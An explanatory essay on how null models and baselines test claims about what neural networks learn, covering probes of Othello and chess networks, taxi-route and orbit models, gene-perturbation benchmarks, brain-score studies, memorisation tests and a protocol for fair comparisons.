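Li's team looked for the board inside the network by training probes to predict whether each tile was empty, black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later probed the same network with different labels. The table gives the best layer for each probe.

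| Source of the answer | Tiles right |
|---|---|
| Always "empty" | 53% |
| The most common state of that tile at that point in the game | 62% |
| Knowing which tiles are occupied, and guessing the colours | about 76% |
| Random-weight network, non-linear probe | 75% |
| Trained network, linear probe for black and white | 80% |
| Trained network, non-linear probe for black and white | 98% |
| Trained network, linear probe for "mine" and "yours" | 99.6% |

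The third row is the calculated score for knowing which tiles are occupied but guessing their colours. About 47% of tiles are occupied, and guessing gets half of those wrong, which leaves about 76% of all tiles correct. A random-weight network does so well because the list of moves directly shows which tiles are occupied, and random layers preserve much of that information. Only scores well above 76% are evidence that a network has worked out the colours. The non-linear probe could in principle have worked them out itself, but the same kind of probe failed on the random network, so the trained network must have done most of the computation.

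Nanda and colleagues found that the network stores the board in a simple form, contrary to what the linear probe's 80% accuracy had first suggested. The probe was trained to label discs black or white, but the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. To get a disc's colour from that, the probe has to combine it with whose turn it is, which a linear function can't do.

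A probe can score well even if the network represents the board only crudely. The "mine" and "yours" probe classified 91% of tiles correctly at the first layer. If all its mistakes were on occupied tiles, it got the owner right for about 81% of those tiles, and rough rules about who tends to hold which tile might be enough for that. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello network with only one layer.

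To test whether the network used its representation of the board, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. They then compared the altered board's N legal moves with the network's N most probable moves and counted the wrong and missing ones. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The edit worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. Nanda and colleagues similarly cut the average from 2.72 to 0.10 just by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer.

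These experiments rule out a board that is present but unused. Both used no edit as the null. A random edit of the same size would have been stricter, but it is very unlikely to produce almost exactly the legal moves of a different board. The probes had also learned only from boards, never from the network's moves, so they could not have learned to force the right output, as a flexible alignment map can.

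### Local rules beside the board

The network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where the probe got all 64 tiles right. This became more common towards the end of the game.

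Because a network might not need every tile to find the legal moves, the researchers also tried looser criteria, which gave similar trends. They suggest that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when an empty tile is increasingly likely to be a legal move. For example, the network could check whether a tile is empty and whether the player's own discs surround it. The network's internal board still matters in these positions, because editing it late in the game changed the predicted moves with only 0.11 errors per case.

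The 2025 definition allows for this mixture. Li and colleagues call a world model causally complete if it determines the network's whole output, and they expect that to be rare outside artificial tasks. A weaker causal model determines one aspect of the output, and a local one holds only for some inputs. They cite the Othello network as an example of a world model existing alongside various brittle heuristics. Evidence of local rules therefore doesn't rule out a board representation, and successfully editing that representation doesn't show that it determines every move.

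In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven kinds of language model. A GPT-2 network trained from scratch on 2,000 random games made illegal moves 49% of the time. The figure fell to 27% with 20,000 games, 10% with two million and under 0.1% with the full set. A network that gets nine moves in ten right may therefore still be far from having learned the rules. The fully trained models also had error rates of 2.8–6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row, although the second move should be no harder than the first for a system that tracks the board.

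Yuan and Søgaard also wanted evidence that did not depend on probes. They fitted a linear map from one network's activations to another's. In one version, they did not specify which activations came from the same position. They report up to 99% accuracy for this version and conclude that the networks share a representation of the board. The result can't be explained by a probe learning the board from its labels, but two networks could also match because both encode the same recent moves or local rules.

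### Same state, same future

A small example shows another reason why legal next moves are weak evidence. A car park has three spaces, and the only tokens are "in" and "out". The car park is a finite automaton, a system with a fixed set of states and rules for which tokens are possible in each state and which state each token leads to.

| Cars inside | Possible next tokens | Is "in, in" possible? |
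|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | Yes |
| 1 | in, out | Yes |
| 2 | in, out | No |
| 3 | out | No |

The possible next tokens are the same with one car or two, so testing single tokens can't show whether a network distinguishes these states, but testing the sequence "in, in" can. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages, any two different states in an automaton with no redundant states can be distinguished by some sequence.

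Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that checking whether single tokens are valid can be a misleading test of a world model. They consider a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board makes a valid move in more than 99% of states.

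They proposed two tests based on longer sequences. "In" and "in, in, out" both leave one car inside, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. If it allows "in, in" after one but not the other, it makes a compression error. "In" and "in, in" leave different numbers of cars, so the network should allow "in, in" after the first but not the second. If it doesn't, it makes a distinction error.

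The two tests detect opposite null models. A program that always allows both tokens never makes a compression error but misses every distinction. A table that stores continuations separately for each history tends to fail the compression test, because nothing in it connects two histories that lead to the same state.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one network on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random walks. Of the first network's routes between new pairs of points, 97% were the shortest possible.

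| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location probe | Compression | Distinction: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

Compression is the share of cases in which the network allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same state. Distinction recall is the share of truly distinguishing sequences that the network treated as distinguishing. Distinction precision is the share of sequences the network treated as distinguishing that truly were distinguishing.

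The low recall of the two shortest-route networks is not good evidence of a bad map. The researchers counted a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%. A network with a perfect map that had learned to take only shortest routes would give a lower probability to any legal turn that was not on one, and the test would count that street as missing from its map. The compression results are harder to explain this way, because such a network should still treat two routes to the same place alike. But the compression measure is strict, since a pair of routes fails if even one continuation differs.

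The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional random errors could distort the drawn map even if the network had learned the right one, so the researchers took routes from the true map and added errors at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, which rules out random errors as the explanation.

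Detours often made the shortest-route network fail. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. The average training route had about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of routes would include at least one detour at that rate, which suggests that almost any detour was enough to make the network fail. The random-walk network handled detours much better, and 97% of its routes were still valid when random legal turns replaced half of its choices.

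A probe correctly identified the taxi's location from these activations 91–99% of the time, yet the routes implied an incoherent map. Both can be true because the probe tests only the current state, while the sequence tests also depend on how each turn changes that state.

Training data made a similar difference in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on both of Vafa and colleagues' tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours. A second network from the 2022 study was trained on about 110,000 championship games. For most pairs of openings that led to the same board, it treated the two openings differently, and it failed as soon as it met detours. A probe had read about 91% of the tiles correctly from that network. The two training sets differ greatly in size as well as in style of play, so the comparison doesn't show which matters.

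### Planets without gravity

A network might represent the state of its world and still not use that representation when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving a trained network many small new tasks. In the car park, the method would attach a random label, 0 or 1, to each number of cars, train the network further on a few labelled histories, and check its answers on others. The network should give the same label to histories that leave the same number of cars, and often give different labels to histories that leave different numbers. A network that always gives the same answer passes the first check but fails the second.

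The labels are random, as in a control task, but memorising them is not enough because the network must also correctly label histories it has not seen. It can do this only by grouping histories by state.

Their main example was a transformer trained on simulated orbits. It predicted planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. Its force predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit them found nothing like Newton's law, and it found different formulas for different samples of solar systems.

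The orbit network worked on new solar systems, so it had not just memorised its training data. But predicting orbits doesn't require Newtonian mechanics, since Kepler could do it from their geometry decades before Newton explained them with forces. The result counts against the network having learned Newtonian mechanics, but it may still have learned some other general description of orbits. Vafa and colleagues think it relied on separate heuristics for different tasks.

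*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) accepts the finding and asks why the forces did not appear, even in a large transformer trained on 20 billion tokens. It links the kind of world model a transformer learns to the transformer's inductive biases, its tendencies to favour some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. If that is right, a different training set-up might produce a different result.

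In Othello, tests with the 2025 method showed that networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves and not by the full position. This may be compatible with the successful edits to the network's internal board, because an edit tests what the network uses to choose moves, while further training tests what it reuses for a new task. The network may reuse whatever is easiest to reach near the output, where it has already turned the board into a list of moves.

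### Chess positions that training could not contain

Researchers can create chess positions that a network is certain not to have seen in training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on over 500 million positions, each labelled with the best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. They excluded every position where a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

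In the tests, the network's moves were always legal on ordinary positions. They were legal in 97.2% of positions with extra pieces and 97.6% of those with same-coloured bishops. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% were legal, though only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. These results rule out the possibility that the network was only looking up stored positions. Because it received the whole board as text, the tests measured whether it had learned the rules, not whether it could keep track of a game.

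On one of their tests, a simple null model does better than the network. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, the network's first move was legal in 96.45% of starting positions. The pawns start on their usual squares, so a program that always moves the king's pawn two squares would score 100%. The boards with extra pieces are better evidence, because no single move is legal on all of them.

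On a set of new chess puzzles, the network's only illegal moves involved pinned pieces, which can't move without exposing the king to attack. It made this mistake in 4 of the 342 puzzles that had a pinned piece. A network that has learned only local rules should make this kind of mistake, because the king's safety can depend on a piece at the other end of the board, while how a knight moves depends on only two squares.

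### Unfamiliar positions, or kings in check?

In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested general-purpose models, whose training data they could not see. They built three sets of 500 chess positions. Familiar positions had occurred in at least 1,000 games between strong players. Intermediate positions came from ten random moves by each side. A program created the unfamiliar positions by scattering the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side over the board.

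Their null model picked a random legal move. In familiar positions, the legal moves of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about a quarter as much value as random ones. In unfamiliar positions, none of the three GPT models did better than random when using little or no reasoning. This comparison is fair only for legal moves, because the null model received a list of them and the language models did not. When the researchers gave illegal moves the maximum penalty, random play beat the GPT models almost everywhere.

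Pleiss and colleagues consider illegal moves their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of familiar positions, 8.2% of intermediate ones and 51.6% of unfamiliar ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. The 72.0% is partly due to a limit on reply length, which cut off 40% of Claude's answers on unfamiliar positions. Excluding those answers, the rate was 54.3%.

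The player to move was also in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions but only 0.4% of the familiar ones, because scattering pieces at random often leaves a king under attack. A player in check must get out of it, which makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. A model that had learned how every piece moves but did not account for check would do well on the familiar set and badly on the unfamiliar one, even if it had memorised no positions.

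Positions with a check accounted for 57–97% of the illegal moves in the unfamiliar set, depending on the model. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning effort played an illegal move 21.9% of the time when in check and 0.9% of the time otherwise. If only 0.4% of the unfamiliar positions had involved a check, as in the familiar set, its overall rate of illegal moves on that set would have been about 1% instead of about 12%. For weaker models, unfamiliarity still seems to matter. Among positions without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in the intermediate set to 51.7% in the unfamiliar one. These sets also differ in the number of pieces and possible moves, which may explain some of the rise.

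### Keeping track of a whole game

*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a network reads the moves of a chess game and outputs the complete state after each one. A state has 75 parts, including the contents of every square and the right to castle, and an answer counts only if all 75 are correct. The networks trained on up to 10 million real games with the true states supplied, so success shows that a network can learn to keep a world model up to date, but not that such a model emerges from predicting moves.

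To rule out shortcuts based on common openings and typical positions, Walker and Lyons also tested the networks on games of random legal moves. Random games tend to last longer than human ones, so they made a second random set cut to the lengths of the human games. The largest versions of four network designs got 99.95–99.99% of states exactly right in human games and 96.60–99.03% in random games of the same length. The random games therefore showed differences between the designs that were barely visible in the human games.

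Length mattered more than unfamiliar moves for one of the four, a recurrent network called Gated DeltaNet, which updates a running summary after each move. The largest version got 98.71% of states right in the shortened random games, the second-best result, but only 61.19% in the full-length ones, the worst. Unfamiliar moves had lowered its accuracy by little more than one percentage point, and the longer games lowered it by another 37.

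## When does a null model itself mislead?

A network can beat a null model only because the null model is weak, or lose to it only because the null model has information that the network lacked. The metric may also give almost the same score to a good prediction and a trivial one. All three problems have come up in a dispute over whether neural networks can predict how a cell reacts when researchers alter one of its genes.

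### Networks that lost to a sum

A gene's expression is roughly how much RNA the cell makes from it. In a perturbation experiment, researchers turn one or two genes up or down and record how the expression of thousands of others changes. Nobody can test every pair of genes in every type of cell, so several groups have trained networks to predict the missing results. Some of these networks are foundation models, which first train on measurements from millions of cells. Their developers hope this teaches the models general relationships between genes.

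Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. For one task, the networks trained on the effects of 100 single genes and 62 pairs, then predicted the effects of 62 other pairs. The null model just adds the separate effects of the two genes:

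expression with A and B = expression with A + expression with B − expression with neither.

The values are logarithms, so if A alone doubles the expression of a third gene and B alone triples it, the formula predicts a sixfold rise. The formula uses no data on pairs. Every network had a substantially larger error than this formula, including when the researchers scored only the genes that changed most.

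The additive formula can't predict interactions, which are cases where the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. For these, the researchers used a null model that always predicts no change from untreated cells. It is counted as predicting an interaction wherever the two separate effects are large, because its prediction is then far below their sum. Some of these predictions are correct, since most real interactions were weaker than the sum. No network predicted interactions better than this null.

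In another task, the networks had to predict the effect of altering a gene that was not altered in any training experiment. None consistently beat the average of all the training responses or a simple linear model. The team had asked the networks' developers to check its code, which makes it less likely that poor setup explains the result.

### Too weak and too strong

The foundation models' developers had compared them with a linear model, among others. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues report that the linear model used to test one network, scGPT, appears to have predicted no change for any gene that was not altered in its training data. Beating such a model shows only that scGPT does somewhat better than predicting no change. A weak null can also make a flawed dataset look sound, as Feng and colleagues argued about partial-input baselines.

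Random numbers are another weak baseline. In *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category*, Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) tested whether the activations of three foundation models help estimate how strongly cells responded to a perturbation. Every method started from the same four summary statistics for the size of the expression change. The table gives R² for the foundation model Geneformer on two human cell lines, RPE1 and K562.

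| Information used | RPE1 | K562 |
|---|---|---|
| Four summary figures only | 0.727 | 0.578 |
| Plus random numbers | 0.659 | 0.542 |
| Plus Geneformer's activations, shuffled between cases | 0.644 | 0.532 |
| Plus the expression changes themselves | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| Plus Geneformer's activations | 0.836 | 0.794 |

Adding random numbers made the estimates worse than the summary figures alone, which inflated Geneformer's lead of 0.18 and 0.25 over the random numbers. Its lead over the ordinary expression data was 0.005 and 0.029.

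Shoeibi and Yousefi specified in advance that a clear success required an average lead over the expression data of at least 0.02, with at least four of five training runs exceeding that figure. On K562, Geneformer's average lead met the threshold, but fewer than four runs exceeded it. The other two models, scGPT and UCE, did worse than the expression data. Only the Geneformer part was preregistered, though the researchers applied the same rule to the other models. The expression data had an advantage because the researchers had used the same measurements to calculate the target quantity.

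A null model is too strong if it already contains the structure that the claim is about, which can easily happen even with a simple model. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) introduced BiPert, a linear model that describes each perturbation by a short list of numbers that is the same for every cell line. Each cell line has its own weights for converting that list into changes in expression. BiPert outperformed existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge at predicting effects in new cell lines. A network that loses to BiPert is a worse predictor, but it may still have learned to separate a perturbation's general effect from a particular cell line's response. BiPert has that separation built in, so it can't be a null model for the claim that a network learned it. Similarly, the additive formula is a fair null for the claim that a network learned interactions,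 but not for the claim that it learned that effects usually add up.

### What each side was told

Baselines with the same name can use quite different information. *PerturbDiff* (2026) compares four versions of the "mean" baseline, which average over all cells, cells of the same type, cells from the same experimental batch, or cells with the same perturbation. The last did best, and it is the only one that uses the identity of the perturbation. Losing to it therefore does not show that a network ignores which gene was altered.

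An extreme case is a nearest-neighbour table in *The Delta Gap* (2026) that uses the true test responses to choose which training responses to average. It scores 0.592, compared with 0.211 when it uses a network's predictions instead. *The Delta Gap* rightly presents 0.592 as an upper bound. The table would be meaningless as a null model because it uses the answers it is tested on.

In Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' test of new genes, the only method that consistently beat all the others was a linear model with extra information, which it had learned from a separate set of perturbation experiments. Its success suggests that perturbation data are more useful for this task than measurements of ordinary cells, but we can infer little from it about networks that never received such data. The Wikipedia entity vectors that rivalled language models at locating places had a comparable advantage, since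 each vector already stood for one particular place.

Unequal information can also favour the network. To simulate a perturbation in two of the foundation models, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues gave them the altered gene's true expression from the test data. These models' failure to beat the simple baselines is more convincing because they had this advantage.

### A metric that rewards the average

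The main reply to these results is that the metrics were at fault. Perturbing many genes puts cells under stress, so a prediction of the general stress response will be partly right for all of them. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (*Systema*, 2025) found such shared responses in widely used datasets. In RPE1 cells, for example, 46% of perturbed cells but only 25% of untreated ones were in the phase before a cell copies its DNA. A common metric correlates the predicted and true changes from untreated cells. For genes not altered in the training data, predicting the average training response beat all three networks they tested on this metric, in all ten datasets.

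Suppose there are 1,000 genes. Every perturbation raises the same 100 of them by one unit, and each perturbation also raises 10 genes of its own by one unit. One prediction contains only the shared response. A better one also includes 5 of the 10 specific genes.

| Correlation with the true change, measured from | Shared response only | Shared response and 5 specific genes |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated cells | 0.95 | 0.97 |
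| The average perturbed cell | None | 0.71 |

Finding half of the specific genes adds only about 0.03 to the score when changes in expression are measured from untreated cells. Measuring them from the average perturbed cell removes the shared response and makes the difference between the predictions obvious.

Noise can also inflate the usual metric. *Spurious correlation inflates performance in single-cell perturbation prediction* points out that researchers use the same untreated cells as the reference for both the predicted and the measured change. If a, b and c are unrelated measurements with equal noise, a − c and b − c have a correlation of 0.5 because both contain the noise in c.

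*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposed metrics that give more weight to genes whose response distinguishes a perturbation from the others. It also estimated the best score a model could be expected to reach, by using half of the cells with a given perturbation to predict the other half. If that score is barely higher than the score for predicting the average response, the metric can barely distinguish a good model from the average. On one of the new metrics, predicting the average always gives a negative score because of how the metric is built, so the informative test is whether a network scores higher.

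*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* examined 13 metrics on 14 datasets and found that squared error and the usual correlation often did a poor job of separating good predictions from trivial ones. On better-calibrated metrics, neural networks beat the average response, the no-change prediction and linear models, and sometimes the additive formula.

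### What the 2026 benchmarks found

*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including three simple baselines, and found that their ranking depended heavily on the metric. In one test on unfamiliar donors, all nine had correlations above 0.9, but their lists of the 50 most affected genes overlapped with the true lists by only about 35%. For new single genes, choosing test genes less like those in training lowered this overlap by 23% but improved squared error by about 10%. Anyone using only squared error would have concluded that the models did better on the less familiar genes.

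Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, checked whether metrics depend on which genes a model gets right. They shuffled the values in a good prediction among the genes, so that the changes had the right sizes but belonged to the wrong genes. Two popular distance measures did not change. They then scored whether predictions had the right direction for the 100 genes that changed most, and subtracted the score of the average training response. A standard regression method using protein sequences beat the average by 2.31 percentage points in RPE1 cells (95% interval 1.45 to 3.18), but did no better than the average in K562 cells. Gene-specific prediction is therefore possible, but the reliable gain was small and came from a method much simpler than the disputed networks.

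*Where Simple Baselines Fail* reports that simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of cases and leave about 30% largely unexplained. On the unexplained cases, three deep networks were better than the baselines at predicting which genes respond and in which direction, but not at predicting the size of the response. Selecting cases where a baseline fails favours any model that makes different mistakes, so this result needs to be read alongside the networks' scores on the other cases.

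Curated test data can also make a null model look better than it is. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen evaluated a rule that always predicts each gene's most common answer, such as "goes up". It was right 62–80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but its performance fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data.

The reply has shown that some conventional scores could hide real differences between a network and the average response, but not that the networks have learned a general model of the cell. In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026), predictors built on foundation models scored in the same range as simple ones, and all of them lost most of their accuracy on responses unlike any in training.

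### Predicting brain activity from the time of the scan

A null model can also show that the test is unsound. Some researchers compare language models with the brain by using a model's activations to predict brain activity in people reading the same text. The accuracy of the prediction is called a brain score. High scores had led some researchers to suggest that the brain, like the model, works by predicting the next word.

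*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data behind an influential study of this kind. It focused on two experiments in which people read passages of three or four sentences and a scanner recorded their brain activity after each sentence. Earlier studies had divided the sentences at random into training and test sets, so a test sentence often had a neighbour from the same passage in the training set. Brain activity for the two sentences was similar because brain signals change slowly.

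The researchers built a null model that received no words. It used only which passage each scan came from and the scan's position in that passage, and it treated nearby scans as similar. With the random split, it predicted brain activity better than the language model GPT2-XL in both experiments. It also accounted for about 82% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

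When the researchers kept each passage entirely in training or entirely in the test set, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers almost reversed. The early and late layers did best with the random split, but the middle layers did best with whole passages. The layers' scores under the two methods were negatively correlated (−0.93 and −0.76). Any theory about which layers resemble the brain would therefore have depended on how the researchers split the data.

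The timing model had information about the experiment that GPT2-XL did not receive directly, so it is not a rival theory of how the brain handles language. It is still a good check on the split, because a model that receives no words should not get the best score on a test of language processing.

Feghhi and colleagues also found that earlier researchers had misread a null model. GPT2-XL with random weights predicted brain activity well, and some had suggested that the network's design makes it resemble the brain even before training. But a model that used only the length of each sentence and its position in the passage predicted brain activity better, and adding the random network to that model did not improve its predictions. The random network reflects sentence length because its activations have a positive average, so their sum grows with every word. For the trained network, sentence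 length, position and static word embeddings explained most of the score. Word senses and sentence structure added a small amount.

### Claims of memorisation need a null too

A researcher who says that a model memorised a text also has to ask how likely the model would be to produce comparable text it never saw. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a published method that counts a sentence as memorised if it finds a shorter prompt that makes the model output the sentence. By this test, Llama 2 13B had memorised a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

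A proper test of a suspect passage compares the probability that the model continues it correctly with the same probability for matched passages that the model can't have seen. The p-value comes from the permutation-test formula, with the unseen passages in place of shuffled labels. A large p-value doesn't rule out memorisation, because a different prompt might still elicit the passage.

Longer passages give clearer evidence. The model reproduced only 0.74% of the 50-token Wikipedia continuations it had trained on, a tenth of the rate for 10-token continuations. But it reproduced just one of the 5,000 supposedly unseen ones, and that one was probably in its training data too.

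To test whether Llama 3.1 had memorised a book from its training data, Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author as a control. They had to clean one control, the new *Hunger Games* novel, because it quotes Edgar Allan Poe, whose poems the model had presumably seen. They counted a passage as memorised if Llama gave it a higher probability than any passage in the control. By this standard, the 70-billion-parameter model, the largest they tested on these books, had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. However, one control book can't provide a false-positive rate, and another book by the same author might have set a different threshold.

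Memorised text can be practically impossible to extract, so a failure to extract it is poor evidence that the model did not store it. Only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word, with 95% probability, within 100,000 attempts. A passage counted as memorised if the model's probability of producing it was at least about 10⁻²¹, and a passage at that threshold would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for the same 95% chance of extraction.

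### One network can do both

A comparison with a lookup table can mislead if we assume that a network either memorises or generalises. In 2020 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that a network may have to memorise in order to generalise as well as possible. Suppose that 10% of the photographs in a bird test show species that appear only once in the training data. A network that doesn't store single examples will probably get most of these photographs wrong, while one that does has a chance of recognising the next bird of each species. The second network can't distinguish a rare species from a mislabelled photograph, so it has to store some errors too. The argument depends on the data having many rare types, because storing single examples brings little benefit when every type is common.

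Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study the combination mathematically. A simple rule determines most of the training labels, which are either +1 or −1. The rest are "facts" with random labels, and the learner isn't told which are which. Researchers measure recall of the facts separately from accuracy on new cases that follow the rule. If 20% of the training examples are facts, three idealised systems would score as follows:

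| System | All training examples | Facts only | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the rule | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| Exact lookup table | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Knows the rule and stores the facts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The system that knows only the rule gets half the facts right because a random label agrees with the rule half the time. Training accuracy can't distinguish the lookup table from the system that memorises the facts and knows the rule, and accuracy on new cases can't distinguish the two systems that know the rule. Showing that a network has done both therefore requires both measurements.

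Farné and colleagues show that a model with enough spare capacity can both learn the rule and store the facts. In many of the kernel methods they analyse, a stronger penalty on large weights improves accuracy on new cases but worsens recall, and only particular kernels achieve the best accuracy and the best recall together. In their experiments with photographs, features learned by deeper networks greatly reduced this conflict.

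### A protocol for a fair comparison

Take the claim that a network can predict the specific effect of turning down a gene that it has never seen altered. A fair test would go as follows:

1. **State the claim.** Say what the network is supposed to have learned and which new cases that should cover. "Predicts the specific effect of a new gene" is a stronger claim than "predicts how cells respond to perturbations", which the average response can satisfy.
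2. **List the rivals.** Include the average training response, the response to the most similar known gene and a good linear model. Random numbers and shuffled activations are useful extra checks but too weak to use alone. Leave out any rival that has the claimed structure built in.
3. **Match their information.** Fit every rival on the same training genes as the network, and refit it for each new split. Keep all experiments on one gene on the same side of the split. If the network uses outside data, such as protein sequences, give the same data to at least one rival.
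4. **Fix the metric and threshold beforehand.** Check that the metric separates the average response from a repeat of the experiment, and that shuffling the genes lowers the score. Then write down the smallest gap that would count as success and the number of training runs, and use the test set once. Shoeibi and Yousefi also set a condition for declaring the whole test invalid, which was that shuffled activations came within 0.02 of the real ones.
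5. **Report the gap with its uncertainty.** Compare the network and the null on the same items, and treat related items as one group. An interval that includes zero leaves the question open, and doesn't show that the two are equal.

Comparing them item by item matters in the last step. Suppose that a network gets 350 of 500 independent items right and the null gets 325, a gap of 5 percentage points. If the researcher treats the two scores as coming from separate tests, the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 10.8 points. But suppose that the network alone is right on 60 items and the null alone on 35. Only those 95 items contribute to the gap, and the standard error is

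√(60 + 35 − 25²/500) / 500 = 1.9 points.

The interval is then about 1.2 to 8.8 points. That excludes zero, but if the researcher had set 2 points as the smallest gap worth claiming, the result would still be inconclusive.
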